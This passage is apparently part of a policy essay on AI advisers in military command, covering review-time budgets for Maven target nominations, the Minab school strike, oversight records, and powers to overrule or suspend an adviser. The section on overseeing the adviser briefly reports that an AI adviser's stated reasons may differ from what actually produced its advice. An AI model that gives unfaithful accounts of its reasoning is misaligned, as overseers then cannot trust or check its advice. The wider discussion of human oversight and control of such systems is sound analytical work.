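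One reply is that commanders' own judgement also leads to avoidable deaths. A commander on a third night without sleep may approve a strike that they would have refused when rested. Most people also care more about soldiers they know than about villagers they will never meet. Software can apply the same weights at any hour. If commanders deciding alone caused 1,000 civilian deaths over a campaign, and a system using weights approved in advance would have caused 800 for the same military results, then relying on the commanders led to 200 more deaths, and it would be little comfort to those families that a human took responsibility.

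Those figures are invented, though real ones like them would seriously weaken the argument for human decisions. The ICRC's statement that well-designed tools may reduce civilian harm refers to tools that support human decisions. A fair test would give officers the same cases when rested and when exhausted, count how often they reversed themselves, and compare both sets of answers with a system's.

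Such a test could measure consistency, but it would have more trouble showing who weighed the costs better, because that comparison is simple only when the military results are the same. If one plan spares fifty villagers but loses the bridge, the people marking the test have to make the disputed judgement themselves. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) make a similar point in *Integrators at War* about AI advice on whether to start a war, which nobody can prove wrong afterwards.

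Consistency can also spread a mistake. A system using an old census may undercount civilians in every headquarters that relies on it until somebody notices, whereas a tired commander may undercount them for only one night.

The risk that a commander will value some civilians' lives less than others' is a better argument for using the machine, at least when its weights are explicit. The experts at the 2016 meeting generally agreed that every civilian life has the same weight in law, whether the person supports the attacker, the enemy or neither. An auditor can check whether a formula gives a lower weight to the people of one province, but has no way to check this in a commander's mind. A language model is harder to inspect than a formula, though the auditor can change the village's name in the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

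The two sides of this dispute can be partly reconciled. DeWees and colleagues think commanders stay responsible if they set the values themselves, even when machines do much of the rest. That seems right if the commander understands the weights given to those values and can refuse the result, but not if the commander merely approves whatever the system recommends. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, an article from the campaign group Project Ploughshares, warns that a commander can remain nominally in charge while a system narrows the options.

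On present evidence, the case for leaving the decision to a human is stronger when a plan deliberately trades lives. But the system should be allowed to point out the commander's inconsistencies, even embarrassing ones, for example by reporting that the commander refused a similar strike earlier that day. The commander must answer for the deaths and for ignoring any forecast that would have prevented them.

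### Counting delay and refusal

When people are already dying, a long check of a plan can lose more lives than it saves. Suppose enemy shelling kills three people an hour while the staff checks a plan to stop it, and there is a 10 percent chance that the plan has a flaw that would kill 200 people. A six-hour check that finds such flaws 70 percent of the time would save an expected 14 lives (0.10 × 0.70 × 200), but 18 people would die during it. A two-hour check that finds half of such flaws would save an expected 10 lives, and six people would die during it, so the shorter check is better than both the long one and no check.

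The longer check may still be right if the flaw could destroy the brigade, and no calculation justifies skipping a feasible check that the target is lawful. Delay can also be an advantage. The ICRC recommends that armed forces preserve "tactical patience" by deliberately slowing down at certain points. Project Ploughshares cites research on action bias, the tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. Waiting should therefore be listed as an option, with its own forecast, including what the brigade might learn and whom the enemy might kill in the meantime.

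The expected losses from refusing a recommendation also need to be weighed. Suppose an AI adviser's plan would lead to 40 deaths if its forecast is right and 100 if it is wrong, while the commander's own plan would lead to 70 in either case. On expected deaths alone, the adviser's plan is better whenever its forecast is more likely right than wrong. If the forecast has a 60 percent chance of being right, the adviser's plan has 64 expected deaths, six fewer than the commander's. A commander can have good reasons to refuse it anyway, such as the danger of the worst case, but distrust of the system isn't enough without some idea of how often it is wrong.

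Deaths from refusing good advice are easy to overlook. If the commander follows a bad recommendation, an inquiry can examine both the recommendation and the resulting deaths, but if the commander refuses a good one, the people it would have saved look like ordinary casualties of war. Recording the forecast for the rejected plan at least lets a later reader compare it with what happened.

### A short written reason

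DeWees and colleagues expect that commanders will have to record their trade-offs explicitly so that machines can use them. In their example, a commander acknowledges a 12 percent chance that a subordinate won't survive a mission and judges the target worth that risk. Putting this in writing is uncomfortable, which is one reason to ask commanders to do it. Gisel notes a suggestion that armed forces keep records of their proportionality decisions and release them after some years, which would help others see what standard commanders apply in practice.

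The record should fit on half a page, and the commander should write it before giving the order, because the reasons may look different once the result is known. For the bridge, it might read:

- Options refused: shelling the far bank first, which the adviser ranked highest (10 soldiers and 30 villagers dead). Sending two battalions by boat, which would arrive after dawn. Waiting a day, which would leave the larger force unable to cross.
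- Costs accepted: about 40 soldiers dead in a night rush, with a 5 percent chance of more than 150. Up to 3 villagers dead from stray fire.
- Reason: the larger force needs the bridge by dawn. Shelling would save about 30 soldiers by killing about 30 villagers, and the brigade can take the bridge without it.
- What would change the decision: scouts find explosives on the bridge, the villagers leave, or the division finds another crossing.

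"The system ranked it first" would not be an adequate reason, because it leaves out which deaths the commander accepted and why. The last entry needs to include facts that somebody can observe before the first soldiers reach the bridge, and the name of the officer who will watch for each one.

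## Deciding when recommendations arrive faster than they can be reviewed

A commander can write half a page of reasons for one river crossing, but not for each of several thousand proposals a day. Almost all the public evidence on how that pace affects judgement comes from target nomination, not from advice on plans.

### How target lists differ from plans

Reviewers tire of target lists because the items are numerous and similar. A recommended course of action comes once or a few times a day and commits much of the force, so an officer who clicks through the 3,000th target of a shift might still spend an evening debating how to cross a river. Evidence from targeting therefore can't show how often commanders would approve a campaign plan without reading it.

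High volume can still affect strategy. With one signature, a commander may approve a plan that contains forty attacks and two hundred assumptions. An AI adviser connected to live reports can also keep revising its plan. If it sent a new ranking every ten minutes, the brigade commander at the bridge would receive 36 in the six hours before the assault. Hurried target reviews can leave errors in the picture of the enemy used to plan the next day.

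### Maven in the war with Iran

The best-known figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. In her account, summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them.

Those figures describe how many targets the system could process, not how many American forces hit. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had claimed more than 12,000 targets hit by early April. That averages about 300 a day since 28 February, although the first day's total was about 1,000. Manson said that total "doesn't have to be because of AI", but Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from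 hours or days to seconds.

The figures don't include how many nominations people rejected. A headquarters that processes 5,000 targets and strikes 300 may be rejecting most of them after careful thought, or it may be approving nearly all of them and running short of aircraft and missiles.

Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the system had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and GZERO Media does not report how many of the targets were wrong or whether he was working on Iran. If nearly all of them were correct, accepting them quickly would have felt reasonable until a wrong one appeared.

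The US military says that commanders always make the final call. The targeter's story is consistent with that, since a commander can make the final call using evidence that someone else accepted in two seconds. Manson is concerned that the process leading up to the decision now moves too fast for people to cross-check.

### A time budget for 5,000 items

Suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift a day. Together they have 14,400 minutes, so 5,000 items get about two minutes and 53 seconds each. At the earlier rate of 1,000 items a day, each item would have got more than 14 minutes.

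The staffing figure is an assumption, not a count of the people who reviewed targets in the Iran campaign. It matches the size of a twenty-person team that Kahn and colleagues mention, which used Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps before 2026. That team performed about as well as an Iraq war targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people.

Real reviewers would have less time than this. If each had ten productive hours in a shift, they would have 2.4 minutes per item. Nominations also come in bursts. If half the day's items arrived within four hours while ten reviewers were on duty, they would have 58 seconds per item. In that time an officer can read a label and look at one picture, but can't request a newer picture or search another database for an old note.

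More staff would help. Giving every item half an hour would take 209 reviewers, about a tenth the size of the Iraq cell. The comparison is loose, because many of the people in that cell were probably gathering information rather than reviewing it. Still, a headquarters that uses AI to replace 2,000 people with 20 loses many of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses raised a similar concern that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was testimony from critics, not the finding of an inquiry. But they could be right even if every officer follows the rules, because requiring a human to approve each target doesn't guarantee enough time to examine it.

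### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously. They described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision. They said the order for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets, information about the site had gaps, the Pentagon had cut civilian-protection staff, and personnel relied too much on AI.

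The most important error was that the main targeting database still listed the school's site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The land had once belonged to a military compound, but the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls separated the school from the compound by about 2017. Commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football field and brightly painted buildings. In 2019 an American analyst noted changes at the site, but the note went into a separate system.

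Central Command staff used Maven to prepare the target list. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven helped staff do in minutes work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. Some staff expected the system to spot old or contradictory intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the attack.

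According to Zee News, Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more of a system than the contract requires.

AI was therefore part of the targeting process, and unnamed officials say that relying on it too heavily contributed to the error. They have not said that an algorithm picked out the school, and no published inquiry has found that AI caused the strike. The news accounts also seem to rely largely on the same officials, so they don't independently confirm one another. The Pentagon investigation began in March and was almost complete by September, according to those officials, but the Pentagon had not released it.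 United Nations investigators reported reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The White House dismissed their report, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

Without AI, planners might have made the same mistake, because the wrong label was already in the database. They might also have caught it if they had spent hours checking each site by hand. The published accounts don't show which is more likely. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it had already found some anomalies. Such a check could conceivably have saved the school. But if staff assumed Maven was already doing this before it had the function, they were worse off than if they had known that nobody had checked.

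### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, attempts to measure AI's effect on civilian deaths in an earlier campaign. It compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures.

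| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19. A few especially deadly strikes could explain the higher rate.

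The rules of the campaign also changed in 2017, when President Trump's administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which meant less vetting by other agencies, as The Intercept (2019) reported. According to The Nation, American forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the militant group Al Shabab, whereas before the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

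These changes alone could explain more strikes and more deaths per strike. The new designation came months before Maven, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under looser rules. It would be better to compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months after Maven arrived, though that might leave few strikes to count. It would still be unclear which strikes involved AI, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this.

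The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies heavily on local reports and grades their quality. In 2025 its *US Forces in Somalia* estimated that American actions there since 2007 had killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces had confirmed five deaths.

In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version published by The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) concludes that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reply to claims that the Somalia campaign was a success for AI. But because of the same gaps in the data, the study can't show that Maven increased harm or rule out that it prevented some. Bot Mutiny quotes the article's statement that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible".

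### Lavender and Gospel

In Gaza, the Israeli military used two AI systems, Lavender and Gospel, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. These reports became a standard example of human approval as a formality.

Later reporting challenged that account. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 article by Dwoskin, write that the early reports were "likely incorrect". They say Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They make this correction in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside. The correction is a good reason to stop citing the reported review times as established fact, but it doesn't show how long reviews took.

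If the correction is right, the main problem was the threshold, and longer reviews might not have helped much. Suppose a system accurately estimates how likely each person is to be a combatant, and commanders accept anyone at 90 percent or above. Of 1,000 people who all score exactly 90 percent, about 100 would not be combatants. A reviewer who sees only the score can't tell which 100, even with an hour for each person. Raising the threshold to 95 percent would take all 1,000 off the list, which would spare those 100 but also leave out about 900 combatants.

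Gary Marcus, a critic of AI, argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that the biggest problem in Gaza may be the decision to tolerate many civilian deaths rather than the algorithms. People made that decision before the algorithms recommended any targets, so neither slower approval nor a more accurate algorithm would have changed it.

### When delay costs lives

The argument for fast approval is strongest when the enemy sets the deadline. If a rocket launcher will fire in ten minutes and then drive away, the defenders have only ten minutes to stop it. If detecting and striking it takes twelve minutes, including eight for review, the launcher will have fired before the strike lands. Cutting the review to one minute reduces the total to five.

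A real need to decide quickly doesn't make an identification correct. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was about 300 metres from the American troops, so the commander had a plausible reason to hurry. But a survivor named Barakat said he was a farm labourer on his way home with two friends, both of whom died. The US military rejected his claim. Maven's detection of the vehicle was correct, but it didn't establish who was inside or what they intended.

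A commander can also create the deadline. The Trump administration chose when to attack Iran, and its order for a huge opening assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Surprise may save aircrews, and an enemy who has time to recover may fire back, so there can be good reasons to destroy air defences and missile launchers on the first night. Those reasons don't justify hitting every fixed building on the list that night, especially one whose use nobody has checked for years. A building can be hit on the third day instead, though the enemy may have moved whatever was inside.

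Commanders can ask what would happen if they decided an hour later, and who would cause it. The risk that a launcher will fire on a town is a reason to decide quickly, but if the delay would mean missing a quota of 1,000 strikes, they have reason to talk to whoever set the quota.

Deciding faster may also save very little time overall. Suppose the brigade at the bridge needs an hour to choose a plan and six hours to bring up the boats. If an AI adviser cuts the hour to one minute, the operation finishes about 14 percent sooner. The staff could usually spend half the time saved on checking the plan and still finish about half an hour early. At Minab, preparation that used to take hours reportedly took minutes, and staff could have used some of the time saved to look at a recent photograph of each site.

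In a fight between moving forces, each side's plan goes out of date as the other moves, so the side that acts faster can still gain a decisive advantage. A commander in that position can't review every recommendation and must choose in advance what to review properly.

### Limiting and sorting the flow

A headquarters can start by limiting how many recommendations it approves. If an adequate review takes half an hour, 20 reviewers can handle 480 a day, and the rest should wait or go to more reviewers. Some genuine targets will escape as a result. Commanders will also feel pressure to shorten reviews, so they should set a minimum review time before the operation and make any reduction an explicit decision.

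A limit on approvals works better if the staff sorts items by how much harm a mistake would do. The 14,400 minutes might be divided like this:

| Treatment | Items | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief look | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| Normal review | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Full review | 50 | 108 | 5,400 |

A brief look might be enough for routine updates about vehicles in open desert, but a strike on a building in a town needs a full review. If fifty recommendations get a full review, the existing staff can spend almost two hours on each. But in the first days of an air war, hundreds could need one.

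The sorting depends on accurate information. The database listed the Minab site as a military facility, so sorting by label might have led staff to review it only briefly. The staff should instead ask what would be at stake if the label were wrong. Regardless of its label, a fixed building with homes nearby and no recent image belongs in the top group.

Random checks can show whether the bottom group is safe. Each day, the reviewers could check 30 of its items for half an hour each, which would use 900 minutes and leave 90 minutes for each item in the top group. If 1 percent of the items in the bottom group were wrong, a week of these checks would have about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of them.

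Software can also help with the sorting by comparing the date of every image with the date of every report, but its warnings take time to examine. If a checking tool flagged 5 percent of 5,000 items and each flag took half an hour to resolve, the work would take 7,500 minutes, more than half of the day's total. Staff should not treat a missing warning as evidence that an item is correct until testers have measured how many errors the tool misses. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports a similar concern from the Brennan Center, a law and policy think tank, that operators, who are generally supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently, may become too willing to defer.

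### Approving in advance and delegating

Some decisions leave no time to ask anyone, so a commander can approve a class of action beforehand, such as shooting down any rocket on course for the base. This works when sensors can tell at that moment whether a target belongs to the class and a mistaken shot would do little harm. "Any facility on the Revolutionary Guards list" would be a poor class to approve, because membership depends on how well somebody has maintained the list. Each approval should also have an expiry date, since a road that carried only military traffic last week may be full of refugees today. Advance approval can't replace the proportionality assessment that the law requires for each attack.

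The commander can also delegate decisions to someone closer to the action. At the bridge, a battalion commander might be authorised to accept the adviser's changes to boat timings and to move the landing site by up to a kilometre. The brigade commander would still decide whether to shell the far bank, fire near the village or abandon the crossing. Limits like these are easier to follow under pressure than an instruction to use good judgement.

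Delegating decisions helps only if the people who receive them have enough time and information. Dividing 5,000 items among 20 officers instead of giving them all to one commander still leaves under three minutes for each item. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that commanders should have access to the intelligence behind a strike so that they can question it directly. Anyone who decides on a commander's behalf should have the same access.

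### Slowing down before irreversible acts

A pause should be compulsory before some actions, however confident the system is, including the first strike on a fixed building, an attack across a new border and an order that commits the last reserve. During the pause, a second officer could look for evidence against the action, using a recent image and at least one source outside the main database. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note was in such a source, though that is easy to see in hindsight, and a rushed second officer might have missed it too.

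A pause must have an exception for cases where waiting would also have irreversible consequences, such as when a unit is about to be overrun. The commander should have to name the people or position that the delay would endanger, so that the exception does not soon cover every strike.

When an AI adviser keeps revising its plan, the brigade commander could have it report only when its leading option changes or a listed assumption fails, such as the assumption that the far bank is empty. If the adviser updates its ranking every ten minutes, this might reduce the 36 rankings it produces in six hours to two or three, which the staff would have time to examine. But the staff could then miss slow changes. If expected losses rose by two soldiers with each update and the ranking stayed the same, the forecast would be 72 higher after six hours, so the staff should also check the whole forecast at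 fixed times.

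## Overseeing the adviser: responsibility, records and the power to stop it

An AI adviser that gave sound advice in March can become unreliable by June if the supplier changes the model, the enemy changes tactics or someone edits a default cost weight. A headquarters needs to notice this before many orders depend on the faulty advice. It also needs a way to stop using the system, and a person who can explain each decision afterwards. Armies get much of this from human advisers through ordinary discipline, which doesn't work on software.

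### What discipline does for a staff officer

If the brigade's intelligence officer reports that the far bank is empty but the first boats then come under fire, the commander can ask what the officer saw and who disagreed. A careless officer can lose their post, and one who hid a report can face a court martial. Knowing this gives officers a reason to mention doubts early.

An AI adviser can also answer questions about its advice, but the experiments with planted hints showed that the reasons it states may not be the ones that produced the advice. It cannot be dismissed from a post as a human adviser can. The supplier can retrain it, but that takes time and may change other behaviour.

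In other ways, software is easier to oversee than an officer. A reviewer can ask it the same question 500 times with one fact changed, which would be impractical with an officer. The software can also log everything it received and produced, whereas an officer may not clearly remember a decision made at three in the morning.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe meaningful human involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces. They rank systems on five levels of autonomy and put advisory AI on the second. At that level, the officer still has full authority to choose, but the system has already shaped the choice by ranking and narrowing the options. Overseeing only the final approval would therefore miss much of the adviser's influence.

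### A named officer, and no power to give orders

Each use of the adviser needs one named officer who is responsible for it, so that an inquiry has a specific person to question. At the bridge, the brigade's plans officer might sign only for the use of the adviser on the crossing plan. Annett and Giordano warn that authority otherwise spreads across designers, commanders and operators until nobody can say who made the decision.

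Naming an officer as responsible for each decision can become a formality. If 20 reviewers share 5,000 nominations a day, each is named on 250 decisions, and few could explain most of theirs a week later. The headquarters may also name someone too junior, such as a captain who accepted a recommendation after a general allowed only three minutes to review it. The record should name both the officer who accepted the advice and whoever set the time limit, the staffing and the default weights.

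The adviser should also have no authority to issue orders, and its network permissions should enforce this. It can draft an order, but only a person can send it to a unit. People tend to weaken this rule for convenience. At first the system only fills in the order form, then someone adds a button that sends it, and later a setting sends routine changes without anyone pressing the button.

American doctrine may be moving away from this rule. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The change from approving to monitoring matters most when an officer overlooks something, because an action that would have waited for approval would instead go ahead unseen.

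A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but what that covers depends on which decisions count as critical. Having a human only monitor the system may be unavoidable when shooting down missiles, because there are only seconds to act, but it is much harder to justify for plans that take hours to carry out.

### What the record has to contain

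A reviewer who wants to know why a commander accepted a plan needs six things.

| Entry | What a reviewer can do with it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Question | See whether the wording pushed the answer | The staff saves a summary, not the exact words |
| Data | Check the age and source of each fact | The record links to a database that has since changed |
| Model version and settings | Run the request again | The supplier has withdrawn that version |
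| Options | See what the commander turned down | The log keeps only the top option |
| Dissent | Find out who saw the problem | Officers stop objecting on the record |
| Reason | Judge the decision | An officer pastes in the adviser's own text |

Software can save the first four items automatically. People have to write the last two, which should take a few minutes if they keep to the half page suggested for the bridge. The data entry needs a copy of what the system received. After a strike like the one at Minab, an inquiry has to know what the database recorded about the building that morning, and someone may have corrected the record since. The log should also keep the adviser's written reasoning as evidence of what the commander read.

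An AI recommendation to send 1,200 soldiers across a river should have at least as good a record as the Pentagon already requires for AI-written software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. They must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any change that affects safety or security.

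Dissent is the hardest entry to get right. An officer may worry that a written objection will hurt their chances of promotion if it proves wrong, and a commander may not want it on file if it proves right. Letting officers send a copy straight to an outside reviewer would help with both problems. The file also lists the brigade's options and weaknesses, which makes it dangerous if the enemy captures it, so the headquarters should send copies to the rear and keep little at the front.

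### Overruling, stopping and carrying on without it

Officers won't use a right to overrule the adviser if doing so would end their careers, and the penalty need not be formal. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo on drone defences, signed by the defence secretary on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. That makes sense for drone defences, where a slow approval can leave a base unprotected.

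If a headquarters required a signed explanation for overruling an AI adviser but none for accepting its advice, tired officers would accept more often. Requiring the same short reason for either decision would remove this pressure. Reviewers should still scrutinize decisions to overrule, because an officer who rejects every recommendation may also cause deaths. They should judge both kinds of decision by what the officer knew at the time.

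A commander can overrule a single recommendation, but sometimes the staff need to stop the whole system. Any duty officer should be able to suspend the adviser, and restarting it should require approval from someone more senior who has had the fault explained to them. The headquarters should write down in advance what triggers a suspension, such as an unannounced model change or two plans in a day that break a hard limit. An enemy who learns these triggers could try to force a suspension at a bad moment, so the staff should keep them secret and be ready to work without the adviser.

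A fallback has to be good enough that the commander would use it. Suppose the staff needs four hours to produce a plan unaided and the assault starts in two. The commander has the right to switch the adviser off but would then have no plan, so may keep using a system that everybody distrusts. It helps if the staff keeps its own rough plan up to date, even a poor one.

A fallback to planning by hand also fails if the officers who knew how to do it have left. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports a proposal by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton to make the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential warfighting skills.

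### Outside reviewers and model changes

Someone outside the operational chain of command should review how the headquarters uses the adviser, because a commander under pressure to take the bridge has reasons not to look for faults in the tool that found the route. The reviewer could come from a test office, an inspector general's office or another command, and needs the security clearance to read the full record and a career that doesn't depend on the commander under review.

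Outside review also needs funding. The Senate armed services committee's draft defence act would require the Pentagon's independent test office to check that systems work against enemies who adapt. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, on top of the staff cuts of 2025.

Reviewers also need to know when the model changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, partly meets this need. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

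A brigade needs more than that, because an office in Washington can approve a change without telling anyone at the bridge. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", and a small update can greatly affect the system's answers to one kind of question. The government's own staff can also alter instructions, data feeds and default weights, which the clause on suppliers doesn't cover. It would be safest for the interface to show every change, so that the commander knows the authorisation has lapsed and the system needs testing again.

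### What a clean sample proves

Sampling means thoroughly checking a random selection of the advice that officers have accepted. It can reveal errors that everyone missed at the time, which a review of known accidents can't.

Imagine that a reviewer checks 100 accepted nominations and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^100. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

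p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

As with the 99 successes needed in testing, a sample of 100 cases with no errors rules out only error rates above about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A headquarters that accepts 1,000 recommendations a day could be making 30 mistakes a day, and the reviewer could still find none in the sample. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the reviewer would need 299 cases without an error, and for 0.1 percent nearly 3,000.

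Two common problems weaken the result further. If reviewers catch only 70 percent of the errors in the sample, the limit rises from 3 to 4.2 percent. If the supplier changed the model halfway through the sample, only 50 cases describe the current version, and the limit for that version is 5.8 percent.

The method suits nominations and routine details, which are numerous and usually have a right answer. A brigade that makes one plan a day would need more than three months to collect 100, and experts might disagree about many of them. For plans, reviewers can sample the parts they can check, such as the timings, the age of each report and whether the stated weights were the commander's. They should also sample rejected advice to learn how often the staff turned down a better plan.

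### Command responsibility in law

Under army doctrine, a commander is responsible for everything the command does or fails to do. In criminal law, command responsibility is narrower. A commander is guilty of crimes committed by subordinates if the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

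An American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on this kind of reasoning in 1945. The rule now appears in Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute and, in a slightly different form, in Article 86 of Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party to either treaty.

The rule that commanders can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes fits an AI adviser badly, because software isn't a subordinate in law and can't commit a crime. A commander who approves a machine's plan is acting personally, so criminal liability depends on what the commander knew and intended. Someone who honestly relied on a badly wrong casualty estimate will usually not have committed a war crime. The attack may have killed many civilians without anyone being criminally liable, which lawyers often call a responsibility gap. The state can still owe compensation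 for violations by its forces, and the army can still remove the commander.

Command responsibility can still apply to the people using the system. If officers launch criminal strikes by accepting target nominations they know to be unreliable, and their commander knows and does nothing, the commander may share the guilt. Samples and dissent files can be evidence of what the commander knew, because a commander who has read that one nomination in ten is wrong can't later claim ignorance.

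This could tempt a commander not to take samples. Under Article 86, a superior's responsibility depends on whether they had information that should have enabled them to see what was happening, so a commander who avoided the information might escape responsibility. Many lawyers read the "should have known" test in Article 28 as stricter, since it can also apply to someone who ought to have asked. An army can prevent this by ordering commanders to take samples, so that failing to do so is itself an offence.

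### Blaming someone who had no chance to judge

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for whether forces use an AI tool lawfully, and that the software can't be held responsible. This is legally sound, but in practice an inquiry may stop at the operator, because the operator's name is on the approval. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

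If an officer had under a minute to review an item and the label was wrong, punishing that officer won't make the next one more careful, because the next one won't have enough time either. Punishment also protects whoever set the pace. Before blaming an operator, an inquiry should find out whether the operator had the relevant information, enough time, the training to understand that information and real freedom to refuse. If any of these was missing, the inquiry should next question whoever took it away or never provided it.

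Kahn is less worried about assigning responsibility, and points out that militaries already have rules for doing so when ships run aground or planes crash, and will write similar ones for autonomous systems. Navies do hold captains to account for groundings that happen while they are asleep. That seems fair because a captain trains the crew, sets the watches and can slow the ship. It would be equally fair to hold a brigade commander to account if they chose how to use the adviser and could switch it off, but less fair if they were ordered to take the system, with the review times already fixed and no staff left to plan without it.

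### What the American rules cover

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon updated it in January 2023. It requires testing, a special review for some weapons and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways, according to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies.

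Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but leaves out software that advises commanders by analysing intelligence, nominating targets or ranking courses of action. They think policymakers overlooked these systems because a human still makes the final decision. Annett and Giordano instead read the directive as requiring human involvement whenever forces use AI systems in operations.

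The official description supports the narrower reading. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) describes duties of care for commanders and operators who authorise or operate "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems", a category that does not include an AI adviser that recommends a river crossing.

Critics disagree about how to fix this. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that links the steps of an attack as a weapon system. That would bring a tool like Maven under the directive's reviews, but it might still exclude an adviser that plans operations without being connected to a weapon. A definition broad enough to include such an adviser could also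 include the software that schedules fuel trucks. A rule covering any system whose advice informs a decision to use force might work better.

The White House memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and a review every year after that. Public reports don't make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and all the criticisms above concern the 2023 version. In a letter about the update, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by systems that recommend targets. Outsiders may find it hard to judge the answer because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

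The White House memorandum also keeps commanders accountable for "these obligations", but in context that means respecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, so the passage doesn't assign responsibility for a bad plan.

### Bills in Congress

The defence act for fiscal 2027 could turn some of this policy into law. The Senate committee finished its draft on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would require systems to let people supervise them, intervene, shut them down and take manual control, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also require the Pentagon to log failures and near misses in one place, and would ban the use of AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

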